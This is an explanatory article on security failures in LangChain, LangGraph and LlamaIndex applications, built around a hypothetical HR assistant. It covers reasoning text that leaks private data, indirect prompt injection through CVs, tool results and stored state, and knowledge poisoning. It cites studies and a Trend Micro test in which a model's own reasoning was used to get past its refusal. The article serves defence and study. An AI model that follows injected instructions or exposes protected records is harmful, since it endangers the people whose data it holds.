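# Reasoning leaks, grounding bypass and tool injection in LangChain and LlamaIndex applications

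## How these applications are built and where untrusted text enters

LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex are open-source libraries for building applications around a large language model, a program that continues the text it receives. These orchestration frameworks connect model calls with document search, stored state and tools (functions that the application can run when the model outputs a call to them). Without these connections, a model cannot read a company's files, keep information from one call to the next or send an email.

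Such applications can have three kinds of security failure. In a reasoning leak, the text that a model writes before or between its answers, known as reasoning text or chain of thought, reaches people or systems that should not see it. In a grounding bypass, an answer is not based on the documents it should be based on, or is based on documents that the application should never have trusted or retrieved. In tool injection, hostile text determines which tool runs, what arguments it receives, or what code or query it executes. All three happen as text moves between parts of an application that deserve different degrees of trust, so it helps to know the path that a single request takes.

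### What each library does

According to *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph* (Runkle, 2026), LangChain launched in October 2022 and LangGraph followed in January 2024, when developers wanted more control than LangChain's chains of steps gave them. Runkle, writing for the company behind both, calls LangChain a framework and LangGraph a runtime. LangChain supplies interchangeable connectors to models and databases, plus a minimal agent, a program in which the model repeatedly chooses the next tool call until it gives an answer. With LangGraph, the developer lays out the application as a graph of steps, some of which call a model while others are plain code. The runtime executes the steps, saves the state and can stop for a person's approval. In Runkle's example of a pipeline for rental applications, a model extracts income and credit history from each application and fixed code does the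 rest. According to LangChain, version 1.0 of its framework runs on LangGraph, so a flaw in LangGraph can affect developers who only call LangChain.

LlamaIndex's core technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a document collection and giving the model the results to answer a question with. LlamaIndex's *Introduction to RAG* (August 2026) divides the work into loading, indexing, storing, querying and evaluation. A typical result is a query engine, which LlamaIndex's *High-Level Concepts* (June 2026) defines as a flow that takes a question in plain language and returns a response and the passages the model received. LlamaIndex also supports agents, and LangChain also supports document search, so they differ largely in emphasis.

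### An HR assistant

Suppose a company of 3,000 people runs an HR assistant on LangChain and LangGraph. The assistant searches a collection of 10,000 documents, each short enough to store whole: 600 policies, 2,400 pages from the staff wiki, 3,000 personnel files and 4,000 CVs from job applicants. Each search returns four documents. The assistant also has two tools, one that looks up leave balances in a database and one that sends email from the HR department's address to any recipient.

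Every employee can use it to ask about policy and their own records, and twelve HR officers may ask about anyone. Applicants have no login, but they wrote two fifths of the collection.

| Store | Who can write to it | What must stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | HR officers (policies, personnel files); any employee (wiki pages); applicants, through an upload form (CVs) | Salaries, disciplinary notes and medical certificates in the personnel files |
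| Leave-balance database | The payroll system; any employee, through the comment box on a leave request | Other people's absences and the reasons for them |
| Execution log, kept for debugging | The application | Any of the above that has passed through a model call |
| Saved conversations | The application; the database administrators | The same, conversation by conversation |

The server process also holds the passwords and keys for the model provider, the database and the mail system. Developers read the execution log, and any outside firm that hosts it can read it too. Each document is stored with fields for its owner and department. The application uses a metadata filter, which is a condition on those fields, to keep one employee's search from returning another's personnel file.

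### One request, step by step

Marta, a warehouse planner, asks how many days of leave she has left and whether she can carry them into next year. The server wraps her question in a message object. According to LangChain's *Messages*, as of November 2026, a message has a role, content and metadata. The system role is for the developer's standing instructions, the human role for the user, the AI role for the model's output and the tool role for tool results. Metadata includes token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word), details specific to the model provider and LangChain's `additional_kwargs` field.

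The application now assembles the prompt. It puts a system message in front, with the assistant's duties, Marta's employee number and a rule against discussing other people's records. It also adds the earlier turns of the conversation and a description of each tool.

Then it searches the documents. Most of the work for this happened earlier, when the application loaded the collection, split any long documents into chunks and passed each piece through an embedding model. LangChain (November 2026) describes such a model as turning text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning land close together. In the tutorial that LangChain published in the version of 31 May 2026, a blog post of 43,131 characters becomes 66 chunks of up to 1,000 characters each. A vector store keeps the chunks with their vectors. At question time the application embeds Marta's question with the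 same model and asks the store for the nearest entries. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a document's vector *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. If Marta's question is at (0.6, 0.8), a policy on carrying leave over at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and a page on parking permits at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. The store ranks the documents by score and returns the top *k*. LangChain's *similarity_search* defaults to *k* = 4 (April 2026), and the HR assistant uses that setting. The score measures only closeness of meaning, not whether a page is true, who wrote it or whether Marta may read it. A plain top-four search also returns four documents even if none is relevant.

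The developer decides where the four documents go next. The May 2026 tutorial shows three options. In the first, the application appends the retrieved text to the system message. In the second, it appends the text to the user's question. In the third, search is a tool, and the text comes back as a tool message if the model calls that tool. The HR assistant uses the first option and always searches before it calls the model, so a line from an applicant's CV can end up in the system message, alongside the company's instructions.

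The model call returns an AI message containing content blocks, each with a type such as "text" or "reasoning". According to LangChain's *ReasoningContentBlock* (November 2026), a reasoning block may hold either a summary of the model's reasoning or the raw reasoning text, which the library often has to extract from the reply by looking for tags around it. In LangChain's example of token counts, the prompt "Hello!" produces 304 output tokens, 256 of them reasoning.

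The model's first reply to Marta contains some reasoning and a tool call, but no answer yet. The tool call is a structured request with the tool's name, its arguments (here Marta's employee number) and an identifier. The framework's own code, not the model, calls the function, and the database returns a balance of 11 days. The framework puts this in a tool message with the same identifier, adds it to the list and calls the model again with the whole list. LangChain's *create_agent*, an undated reference page, describes the same loop, which alternates between model and tools until a reply contains no more tool calls. LangChain's *Agents*, also undated, adds that the loop can end when it reaches an iteration limit. In the second call, the model tells Marta that she has 11 days and may carry five of them into the new year. If she had asked for written confirmation, the model would have requested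 the email tool in the same way, and it would have written both the recipient's address and the text of the email.

Before showing Marta the reply, the application has to separate the text blocks from the rest. Anthropic's models return reasoning in blocks of type "thinking", while OpenAI's use "reasoning". LangChain documents a `content_blocks` property that converts both to one standard type, but the message's raw `content` field keeps the provider's format unless the developer opts into the standard one. Code that reads the raw field and removes only blocks labelled "reasoning" would let Anthropic's through. Some developers want to show the reasoning, and LangChain (November 2026) has a guide to displaying it in a collapsible panel.

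Streaming makes parsing harder. The reply arrives in small chunks, and the application forwards each one to Marta's browser immediately so that she doesn't have to wait for the full reply. A check on the finished answer can't block text she has already seen.

A run can leave two records. LangSmith, LangChain's logging service, records each turn, tool result and model response in the execution log if the developer has switched it on. LangGraph saves copies of the agent's state, including its messages, as checkpoints from which a run can resume. LangChain's *Checkpointers* (July 2026) explains that the runtime saves a checkpoint at the boundary of each step and files it under a thread identifier, which in this example identifies Marta's conversation. A simple graph with two steps leaves four checkpoints. When Marta returns the next morning, the application loads the latest one and continues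 from there. Authorised code can also edit the saved state, which creates a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The provider's software flattens the message list, including the company's rules and the documents, into a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each role begins. The model computes each next token from everything before it. Training makes models give more weight to text in the system role, but this learned tendency does not enforce a separation between roles. Language models lack the separate channels that let a database receive a query and the values to look up without ever executing a value as a command.

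Retrieved text can change a model's behavior even when no attacker is involved. The blog post in LangChain's May 2026 tutorial happens to describe the JSON response format of an early agent called Auto-GPT. LangChain warned that if a question retrieves that passage, the model may mistake the description for an instruction and answer in JSON, a format meant for programs, instead of ordinary prose. In the tutorial, LangChain recommends telling the model to treat retrieved text as data only, wrapping that text in delimiters and checking the format of the reply, but says that none of these measures is foolproof. LangChain states this more directly in the rewritten version that was online in November 2026: "No prompt or delimiter strategy fully prevents indirect prompt injection."

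Prompt injection is the deliberate use of this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's, as Marta might to get a colleague's salary. In indirect prompt injection, someone else puts instructions in a document, web page or tool result, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the application. An applicant cannot log in to the HR assistant, but instructions in a CV would run in the session of any employee whose question retrieved it. If that employee is an HR officer, the agent has an HR officer's access.

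### Where text crosses into a more trusted part

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 64 papers on attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts. In 42 of them it is the document collection, before any search takes place. Only 4 of the 56 papers on defences work mainly at that point. The survey leaves out attacks confined to the user's prompt, and its map follows the documents, so it has no separate place for an agent's tools or saved state. The HR assistant has eight crossings:

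- Marta's message enters the prompt. Tool injection can begin here, by direct prompt injection. So can a reasoning leak, if she asks about something that the prompt contains and the answer must withhold.
- Wiki pages and CVs enter the collection. Somebody can plant a false document so that searches retrieve it and it changes the answer, which is knowledge poisoning and a form of grounding bypass.
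- Values from a request enter the search query. The metadata filter needs a department or an owner's name, and if the database reads such a value as part of the command, whoever supplied the value can rewrite the search. That is tool injection, and it becomes a grounding bypass once the search returns documents that Marta may not see.
- The four retrieved documents enter the prompt. Indirect prompt injection arrives this way and can lead to tool injection or to a grounding bypass. If one of the four is a colleague's personnel file, the model may also repeat its contents in the reasoning text.
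- The model's output becomes a tool's arguments. An email address or a database query that the model wrote may derive from any text in the prompt, including a stranger's, so tool injection can begin here even if the tool itself has no fault.
- Tool results enter the next model call. The leave database looks like a trusted source, but its comment box is open to every employee. Tool injection and grounding bypass can both start from a comment.
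- The model's reply enters the parser and goes on to the browser. If the parser takes reasoning for answer text, or the application streams every block it receives, the result is a reasoning leak.
- Saved messages return to the running program. Rebuilding program objects from stored data is called deserialisation, and a loader that lets the data choose which objects to build can turn text that a model once wrote into code running on the server, next to the passwords and keys. This is tool injection at its most damaging. The stored copies can also cause a reasoning leak without any attack, since anyone who may open the log or the checkpoints can read the reasoning text in them.

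## How reasoning text reaches users through ChatOllama and LangGraph

Suppose the company doesn't want to send personnel data to an outside provider, so it runs the HR assistant's model on its own server with Ollama, an open-source program for running language models. LangChain connects to Ollama through its ChatOllama class. Several models that Ollama offers, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, write reasoning text before they answer. ChatOllama's `reasoning` setting determines where this text goes. By default, this text can end up in the part of the message that the application shows to users.

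### One message under each setting

Marta asks why her manager refused her leave request for 14–18 December. The leave-balance tool returns her remaining balance of 11 days and the manager's comment on the request, which mentions that her colleague Piotr is having surgery that week. The model first reasons, "The comment says Piotr is having surgery. That is private, so I will only mention cover." Then it answers, "Your team needs cover that week. You still have 11 days to take." Piotr's surgery is a hidden leak, meaning protected information that appears in the reasoning text but not in the final answer.

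LangChain's *ChatOllama*, in the version online in November 2026, describes what each value does. `True` turns reasoning on and moves it out of the main content, into a field of the message metadata named `reasoning_content`. `False` turns reasoning off. `None`, the default, leaves the choice to the model. If the model reasons by default, the reasoning stays in the main content between two think tags, markers that show where it starts and ends. A named level turns reasoning on at a chosen intensity, which only the gpt-oss models support. For Marta's question, the results are:

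| `reasoning` | Main content | `additional_kwargs` |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | Your team needs cover that week. You still have 11 days to take. | `reasoning_content`: The comment says Piotr is having surgery. That is private, so I will only mention cover. |
| `False` | An answer that the model wrote without reasoning first | No reasoning |
| `None`, with a model that reasons by default | (opening think tag) The comment says Piotr is having surgery. That is private, so I will only mention cover. (closing think tag) Your team needs cover that week. You still have 11 days to take. | No reasoning |
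| `"low"`, `"medium"` or `"high"`, with gpt-oss | As for `True` | As for `True`, but shorter or longer |

When ChatOllama's `reasoning` parameter is `None`, an application that displays the message content shows Marta the reasoning text about the surgery. When it is `True`, that text is no longer in the content, but it is still in the message object, so code that sends the whole object to the browser still sends the text.

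### Why the default leaves the tags in

LangChain first offered an option to separate reasoning from the rest of the content, `extract_reasoning`, in langchain-ollama 0.3.0. According to the description of the code change, LangChain's *ollama*, reasoning blocks in the content made reasoning models hard to fit into existing applications. Turning reasoning off was unattractive because reasoning improves the models' performance. The description also says that Ollama itself should probably separate the reasoning.

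Ollama began separating reasoning from answers in May 2025. When a request sets the `think` parameter to true, the reply has one field for the reasoning and another for the answer (Ollama, *Thinking*, 2025). The feature is opt-in to avoid breaking existing programs, according to a developers' note from the same week (Ollama, 2025). If a request doesn't specify `think`, Ollama behaves as it did before, which for DeepSeek-R1 meant leaving the reasoning and its tags in the content.

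ChatOllama relies on this server feature. In the source code that LangChain published with its version 0.3 documentation (November 2025 copy), the connector copies the value of `reasoning` into `think` and does not search for tags. It copies Ollama's separate reasoning field from the reply into the metadata only if `reasoning` is `True` or a named level, and it passes on the main content unchanged. If `reasoning` is `None`, the connector therefore does not request separation, and nothing later in its code separates the reasoning from the main content.

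Ollama has since changed its own default. By May 2026, Ollama's *Thinking* described reasoning as on by default for supported models, in both the API and the command line. The November 2026 version explains that an empty `think` value selects the model's default and that reasoning and answer use separate fields. On such a server, `None` should produce content without reasoning. The November 2025 connector would also discard the reasoning, since it copies that field only when the setting is on. These predictions are based on the code and documentation, not on a test. LangChain's reference page still warned about tags in November 2026. The same application code may show Piotr's surgery with one server version and hide it with another, so a developer should choose `True` or `False` explicitly and check an actual reply.

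`False` also has an exception for models that cannot stop reasoning. In May 2026, Ollama noted that gpt-oss ignores true and false and that users cannot fully switch off its reasoning. By November, Ollama had a general rule that such models use their lowest reasoning level instead. LangChain says the model performs no reasoning under `False`, which is too strong for these models. The connector would drop the separate reasoning field, but only after the model had written the text.

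### Which model calls LangGraph forwards

Developers choose what a LangGraph application streams by setting a stream mode. In documentation from LangGraph 1.2 or later, LangChain describes `messages` mode as streaming model output token by token from any part of the graph, including steps, tools and subgraphs (graphs that serve as one step of a larger graph). Each streamed item contains a piece of a message and metadata, such as the name of the step that produced it.

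This covers more than the model call that writes the reply. Suppose the HR assistant first makes another call to decide whether a question concerns somebody else's records. Marta's browser would also receive that call's output, unless the developer excludes it.

LangChain's `create_agent` function returns a finished graph, so an agent becomes a subgraph when a developer makes it a step in a larger graph. The outer graph then emits none of the agent's tokens unless the developer passes `subgraphs=True`. LangChain's *Why is token-by-token streaming not working after upgrading LangGraph?* (2025) explains that the change came with LangGraph 0.4.0, after which some developers received only complete messages. The first solution it lists is to turn on subgraph streaming. That restores the missing tokens, but it applies to every subgraph, so a helper agent whose output wasn't meant for users starts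 streaming too. For duplicate content from `create_agent`, the same page recommends a filter that passes only the final step.

LangChain's reference page for *StreamMessagesHandler*, the component behind `messages` mode, lists two sources of streamed text, model stream events and the outputs of steps. A step that saves nothing may therefore still stream text from its model call. Turning off token streaming for a model may not keep its message private either, if the step returns the finished message. LangChain documents similar behaviour for the newer event streaming, in which whole messages that a step returns also enter the message stream.

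*Trouble Disabling Streamed Chunks*, a thread on LangChain's forum, shows the first of these situations. A developer using version 1 of the JavaScript libraries had an agent that generated conversation titles. Its step returned an empty update, so the title never entered the saved messages, but users still saw it in the chat for a second before it vanished. The developer had switched off streaming in two ways and added the `nostream` tag, which LangChain documents as the way to keep a model call out of the stream. Nobody in the thread explained why this had no effect. Another user suggested marking the agent's messages so that the browser could filter them, but the mark appeared only on the final message, after all the unmarked chunks. Someone replying to vslaykovsky in *Cannot disable streaming from LLMs in Langgraph Platform + Langgraph React library* complains of a similar problem with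 calls whose output the graph does not store.

The text in the first thread was a harmless title. If the call had been a check on Marta's access rights, she could have read or copied the result in the same few seconds.

### Planning text in an ordinary text block

In *Reasoning tokens being returned in langgraph stream*, sagi.l asked LangChain's forum about an application with a main graph and several subgraphs, each containing an agent that called GPT-5 mini through Microsoft Azure. Occasionally, a single model call returned two content blocks, both with the type "text". The first held the answer, and the second held what looked like notes for the next reply, including "Need to respond concisely." Both blocks reached the user interface.

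A filter that removes "reasoning" blocks would have let the second block through, because its label doesn't distinguish it from an answer. Such a filter can act only on the label the provider or connector assigned.

sagi.l's code used position instead. If the content was a list, it forwarded only the first element, and sagi.l expected this to exclude the second block. LangChain's definition of a reasoning block suggests why it might not have. LangChain describes a block's `index` as its place in the aggregate response, for use during streaming. During streaming, a chunk may carry a list with just one element, taken from whichever block the model is writing at that moment. The first element of one chunk would belong to block 0, and the first element of a later chunk to block 1. Code that always takes the first element would then forward everything. The record that sagi.l posted from Langfuse,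 a logging service, shows the assembled message, where the two blocks do sit side by side.

This would explain why the filter failed, but not why the notes had the type "text". One reply called the behaviour expected with GPT-5. sagi.l answered that the application had never asked for reasoning summaries and that the log showed an ordinary content item, not a summary. Someone also suggested keeping only blocks with index 0, but soon withdrew the suggestion as possibly a bad idea. It would fail with models that put reasoning first, because block 0 would then be the reasoning. sagi.l could not reproduce the problem locally, and nobody had established the cause when the thread ended. The notes may have been reasoning that some component mislabelled, or the model may have written them as part of its answer.

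### LlamaIndex and the ReAct format

In LlamaIndex, each model provider has its own connector, which determines which field receives the reasoning. LlamaIndex's *Ollama*, an undated page with the connector's source code, shows that messages consist of typed blocks. If Ollama returns reasoning separately from the answer, the connector puts it in a `ThinkingBlock` before the `TextBlock` that holds the answer. During streaming, `delta` carries only new answer text, while new reasoning goes into `thinking_delta`, inside `additional_kwargs`. An application that prints `delta` therefore shows the user only the answer. A developer who switches providers has to check these fields again.

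Like LangChain's connector, LlamaIndex's Ollama connector sets `thinking` to `None` by default, but it stores reasoning whenever Ollama returns it separately from the answer, whatever the setting. With a current Ollama server and default settings, LlamaIndex's code would keep the note about Piotr, while LangChain's November 2025 code would drop it. LlamaIndex also keeps Ollama's reply in a field named `raw`, so deleting the `ThinkingBlock` leaves a second copy of the reasoning in the same response object.

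If the general setting for reasoning is on, a developer can't switch reasoning off for one sensitive question by passing `think=False` with that call. The connector combines the per-call value with the general setting using `or`, and in Python `False or True` is `True`.

Neither connector checks the content for tags. If an older server leaves the reasoning inline, LlamaIndex puts it in the `TextBlock`, the same type it uses for answers.

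Agents in the older ReAct format (the name combines "reasoning" and "acting") have no separate field for reasoning. The model writes plain text with labels at the start of lines. "Thought:" introduces reasoning, other labels introduce the tool name and its input, and another introduces the final answer. The application has to find these labels before it can run a tool or show an answer. For Marta's question, Piotr's surgery would appear in a "Thought:" line but not in the text after the answer label.

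This works only if the model follows the format. If the model leaves out the answer label, the parser has to reject the reply or guess. A parser that guesses by treating unlabelled text as the answer sends the thought to Marta. Rejecting the reply is safer, as long as the error message does not quote it. Streaming is harder because the answer comes last. The application must hold back everything until the label arrives, and the label can be split across chunks.

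### An upgrade that exposed the reasoning

An application can start leaking internal text without any change to its own code. n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, connects to Ollama through LangChain's JavaScript connector. In *AI Agent Node outputs internal "Thinking Process" after upgrading to v1.123.0*, a user reported that version 1.122.5 returned only the final answer, while 1.123.0 returned the reasoning before the answer. When the user typed "hi", Qwen 3 produced several sentences about guidelines, tone and grammar before its greeting. Another user saw a record of a tool call, with its result and an internal user number.

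Several users confirmed that updating the connector to version 1.0.3 fixed the problem. According to LangChain's changelog, that release separates thinking content into the `reasoning_content` field. Version 1.2.1 later set the same field for events streamed from an agent, so the first fix had not covered every route. Users of n8n 2.3.0 were still reporting the problem with gpt-oss. One reply told them to update the connector and rebuild the installation themselves, which suggests that their copy of n8n still contained the older connector.

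### Other places that keep a copy

Even if Marta never sees the reasoning, the application may store or send it elsewhere:

- The execution log in sagi.l's case, kept in Langfuse, contained the planning text that had reached the screen. Console output can contain it too: esbh25, in *GPT-OSS with ChatOllama thinking process seems to be misconfigured*, reported that LangChain's debug mode appeared to show the thinking tokens after a change to the `reasoning` setting.
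- Chat history can carry reasoning back into the prompt. The November 2025 version of ChatOllama resends the main content of earlier messages but not their metadata. Reasoning that it stored separately therefore stays behind, while reasoning between think tags returns to the prompt every time. The LlamaIndex connector resends its `ThinkingBlock` on purpose.
- Checkpoints include message metadata, so setting `reasoning=True` keeps the surgery out of the displayed answer but not out of the database, and attackers have had ways to steal stored histories, which a later section covers.
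- Other stream modes can send these stored messages to the browser. According to LangChain, `values` sends the full state after each step, and `debug` includes the full state as well. Marta could then open her browser's developer tools and read a `reasoning_content` field that the page does not display.

### How well the remedies work

Instructing the model not to output its reasoning is the easiest remedy but also the weakest, because the application cannot enforce instructions in a prompt. In the n8n thread, a user who tried such an instruction found that gpt-oss did not follow it. The LangChain code description quotes a developer's comment that removing the tags by prompting seemed very challenging.

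Tag stripping uses code to remove the reasoning text. The same description quotes a short loop, written for an earlier LangChain project and called a hack by its author, that deletes everything from an opening think tag to the closing one. The loop runs only while the text contains both tags, so it removes nothing if either is missing.

A closing tag can be missing because the reply was cut off at the token limit, which ChatOllama sets with `num_predict`. In LangChain's example, DeepSeek-R1 produced 3,615 tokens when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". With a limit of 1,000, such a reply would probably end in the middle of the reasoning. The loop would find no closing tag and leave the whole text in place, so the user would see reasoning and no answer.

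Some models also omit the opening tag. Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models* documents that DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning on, returns the reasoning, a closing tag and then the answer, with no opening tag. *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, a thread on the forum of the model server vLLM, reports that GLM-4.7 omits it only sometimes. When it does, vLLM's parser returns an empty reasoning field even though the model has reasoned, so an empty field does not prove that the content is free of reasoning text.

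Streaming makes reasoning harder to filter because a tag can be split across two chunks, and a filter that inspects one chunk at a time will miss it. The LangChain description includes a sample filter that collects chunks in a buffer and searches the buffer. It recognises a split tag, but only after sending the first piece. Once the buffer contains a tag, the filter moves later chunks into the metadata until it has seen both tags. The format that Google documents for DeepSeek V3.1 has no opening tag, so the filter would send the reasoning as ordinary content. After the closing tag, it would move the entire answer into the metadata because it had still not seen an opening tag. Marta would see the reasoning about Piotr's surgery but not the number of days she has left.

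A sounder filter would hold back any trailing text that could be the start of a tag, and would release nothing until it had determined whether the reply began with reasoning. If the model sometimes omits the opening tag, the filter can't determine this until the closing tag arrives or the reply ends, and by then most of the benefit of streaming is lost.

If the provider separates reasoning from the answer into typed blocks, an application doesn't have to search for tags. It can read LangChain's standardised `content_blocks` and forward only "text" blocks. This is safer than removing known reasoning types because it also excludes unfamiliar types, though it would still have forwarded both of sagi.l's blocks. The interface also has to handle the types correctly at every stage of the reply. Red Hat's *Model thinking text bleeds into main response area during streaming* describes an assistant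 that put reasoning in a collapsible box. When the assistant was connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, reasoning appeared in the main response area during streaming. The finished view could look correct, so a tester who checked only finished replies could miss the bug. Red Hat has since marked it as resolved.

The strictest remedy is to let only one field, `answer`, reach the user. The HR assistant would wait for the graph to finish and require the last model call to return a structured reply containing only that field. Code would check the structure, copy the field into a new object and send only that object. Think tags outside that field, message metadata, tool results and helper agents' output would stay on the server. Any check for private data could run before Marta saw anything.

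A workaround in the n8n thread comes close to this. One user forced the model to answer in JSON and passed the result through a parser for a fixed structure. For another user, gpt-oss named the field "message" instead of "response" and added extra fields, and the workflow failed. Though a nuisance in a chat application, this is the safer way to fail because an invalid reply never reaches the user. The application can ask the model again or show a standard apology.

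The drawback is that Marta waits for the whole reply. While she waits, the application can use LangGraph's `custom` mode to send progress messages written by the developer, such as "Checking your leave balance", which contain no model output. Reasoning can still leak if the model writes its notes into the `answer` field, because the structure is valid and the application sends them.

### Whether users should see the reasoning at all

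In its guide to reasoning panels, LangChain argues for showing users how the model arrived at its response, which it expects to build trust. Developers can find where the model went wrong, experts can validate a recommendation and auditors in regulated industries can inspect the reasoning. LangChain also mentions teaching, where the steps may be more useful than the result. LangChain recommends keeping the panel collapsed by default, with a short preview of the text inside.

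The security company Trend Micro recommends the opposite, advising developers of chat applications to filter the text between think tags out of replies. It based this advice on attacks against DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that returned its reasoning between those tags. In one test, the system message contained a secret API key, which is a password for another service, and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked a question that didn't request the key, but the model wrote the key into its reasoning while working out what a request to that service would look like. The final answer did not contain the key. In a second test, the testers asked the model why it had refused a request, found exceptions described in its reasoning and used them to design an attack that got past the refusal.

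The first test shows that such a leak can happen without the user looking for it, but it is only one example. The experiments in the next section measure how often it happens. Trend Micro also ran Garak, an automated testing tool, and found higher success rates for theft of sensitive data and for insecure output than for the other kinds of attack it tried. The article's opening summary attributes this to the exposed reasoning, but in the body Trend Micro only suspects that the tags play a part and says that confirming it needs more research. The published results compare kinds of attack on one model, not the same model with and without visible reasoning, so they don't show whether the exposed reasoning raised the success rates.

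Filtering also leaves the key in the prompt, so another question might lead the model to include it in the answer. Removing the key protects every output, not just the filtered one. Trend Micro says that system messages should never contain sensitive information.

The two recommendations conflict less once it is clear who reads the reasoning. Debugging and auditing require some staff to read it, but not Marta. The twelve HR officers could do the expert review, since they may already ask about anyone, as long as the prompt contains no passwords or other secrets they shouldn't have. Transparency and teaching are the reasons for showing reasoning to ordinary users, but they are weak reasons for an HR assistant to display notes about colleagues' health. Collapsing the panel doesn't change this, because the text is already in the browser and LangChain's suggested preview shows the beginning of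 it. Showing reasoning is much less risky in a tutoring application whose prompts contain only textbook exercises.

Restricted logging is a compromise. In *How to separate reasoning(chain of thoughts) and final response in LangChain v1*, UK59 asked for a way to keep the agent's reasoning in internal logs and give the user a separate response. The replies pointed to LangChain's documentation, and the thread ended without a worked solution. Willison (2026), in *New release of LLM adds support for reasoning traces*, describes a command-line tool that makes a similar separation by printing reasoning to standard error, a channel that programs normally use for diagnostics. A person at the terminal can read the reasoning, while a script that captures standard output gets only the answer.

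For the HR assistant, the developer would set `reasoning=True` to put the reasoning in its own field, then write that field to a separate log before the reply leaves the server. Only a few named people could open this log, and the company would delete entries after a fixed period. The developer would also remove the field from the message before LangGraph saves a checkpoint, and exclude it from the general execution log. Otherwise, the developers and the outside hosting firm could still read about Piotr's surgery in the ordinary logs. The restricted log would contain sensitive notes about 3,000 employees, so the company should keep it only if somebody uses it for debugging or audit.

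## Experiments on private data in reasoning text

The API key that leaked in Trend Micro's test was a single case. Four studies have used invented people, passwords and tool results to measure how often models write private data into their reasoning. Most of the models did so regularly. Two of the studies also instructed the models to leave the data out, but this had almost no effect.

### Two test designs

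Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested 13 models with 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. In each test, the model acts as a personal assistant and receives its user's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and an outside request for one field of the profile. It should share the field only if the task requires it. For example, it should share the user's age when booking a doctor's appointment but not when making a dinner reservation. Combining 20 profiles, 26 fields and 8 tasks gives 4,160 test items.

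The utility score is the percentage of appropriate fields that the model shares. The privacy score is the percentage of items in which it leaks nothing inappropriate. To detect leaks, a second model, GPT-4o mini, lists the personal data in a text, and a program compares the list with the profile. Green and colleagues ran this check separately on the answers and on the reasoning.

In that test, the private data belongs to the person the model works for. In the HR assistant, Marta asks the question, but the private data is Piotr's. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tests this situation, where the data belongs to someone other than the user. The system message contains three invented records, belonging to the logged-in user, a target and a bystander, and a rule that the model may give personal data only to the person it is about. One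 of the five settings is an HR assistant at a logistics company.

The user makes one of seven requests. In one, the user asks directly for the target's social security number and diagnosis. In three, the user gives a wrong value and asks the model to correct it, and in the other three, the user asks for a translation, summary or export of records. The five settings, three languages for the rule and six for the request produce 90 scenarios, and running all seven requests in each makes 630 requests. A program then searches each reply for protected identifiers, such as numbers, birth dates, addresses and diagnoses.

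Neither study ran a LangChain or LlamaIndex application. Both put the records directly into the prompt, so no metadata filter could keep them out, and neither setup included an output check. The people in the records were synthetic, and the requests were meant to test the limits of the rule. The results therefore show how models behave in these tests but don't measure how often deployed applications leak. They are most relevant to applications that put other people's records in the prompt and rely on an instruction to protect them.

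### Why the data appears

Green and colleagues told the models to replace sensitive values in their reasoning with placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5.37% of its reasoning texts, and the other seven reasoning models did so in about 1% or fewer. At least one real value appeared in 19% of the reasoning texts from s1, 78% of those from its successor, s1.1, and around half of those from the other six models.

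The researchers then read 100 leaking reasoning texts to find out why they leaked. They classified 74.8% of the leaks as plain recollection of a single field. For example, when a model is asked for the user's age, it restates the request, writes that the user is 34, and only then reasons about whether to share the age. Another 16.5% of the leaks involved several fields, and in 6.8% the model referred to the user by name.

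Leaks in answers had other causes, and the most common in a sample of 100 leaking answers was misunderstanding the task or the situation, at 39.8%. In 15.6% the model justified sharing a field because it seemed less sensitive than others, and in 10.9% it trusted whoever was asking. Better judgment could prevent these leaks but would do little to prevent recollection, because a model can write down a value and then correctly decide to withhold it, as with Piotr's surgery.

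Some models repeat private data even when the question has nothing to do with it. Otroshi Shahreza asked about the deadline for a form while the three records were still in the prompt. Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, reproduced other people's data in 32% of its replies, compared with 0–7% for the other six models tested.

### Hidden leaks and exposure

Otroshi Shahreza counts a record in the answer as an answer leak, whether or not the reasoning contains it too. Adding the hidden leaks gives the exposure:

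exposure = answer leaks + hidden leaks

The table shows results for the 630 requests with reasoning on. It covers complete replies, in which the model finished reasoning within the 8,192-token limit. The last column, calculated from the rounded rates, gives hidden leaks as a share of the replies whose answers withheld the record.

| Model | Answer leaks | Hidden leaks | Exposure | Hidden leaks among clean answers |
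|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% | 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% | 35% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% | 52% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A low rate of hidden leaks, where the record appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, can be misleading. Gemma 4 31B has few because it rarely writes the record in either place. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, also has few, but because it usually includes the record in its answer. When its answer leaves the record out, the reasoning still contains it about a third of the time.

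Olmo 3.1 32B Think would look safe to a tester who read only its answers, but half of its replies contain a protected record when the reasoning is included. It would be a poor choice for an assistant with a reasoning panel, but much better for an application that sends users only the final answer and keeps no general log of the reasoning. Gemma 4 31B does well on both answers alone and full replies, so a developer can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different model.

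Turning reasoning on makes Qwen3 8B leak the record less often in its final answers but more often overall. The model leaks the record in 55% of answers with reasoning off and 42% with reasoning on, so a test of final answers alone would show a 13-point improvement. But with reasoning on, another 22% of replies contain the record only in the reasoning. In total, 65% of those replies expose the record (the rounded figures add up to 64%), 10 points more than with reasoning off.

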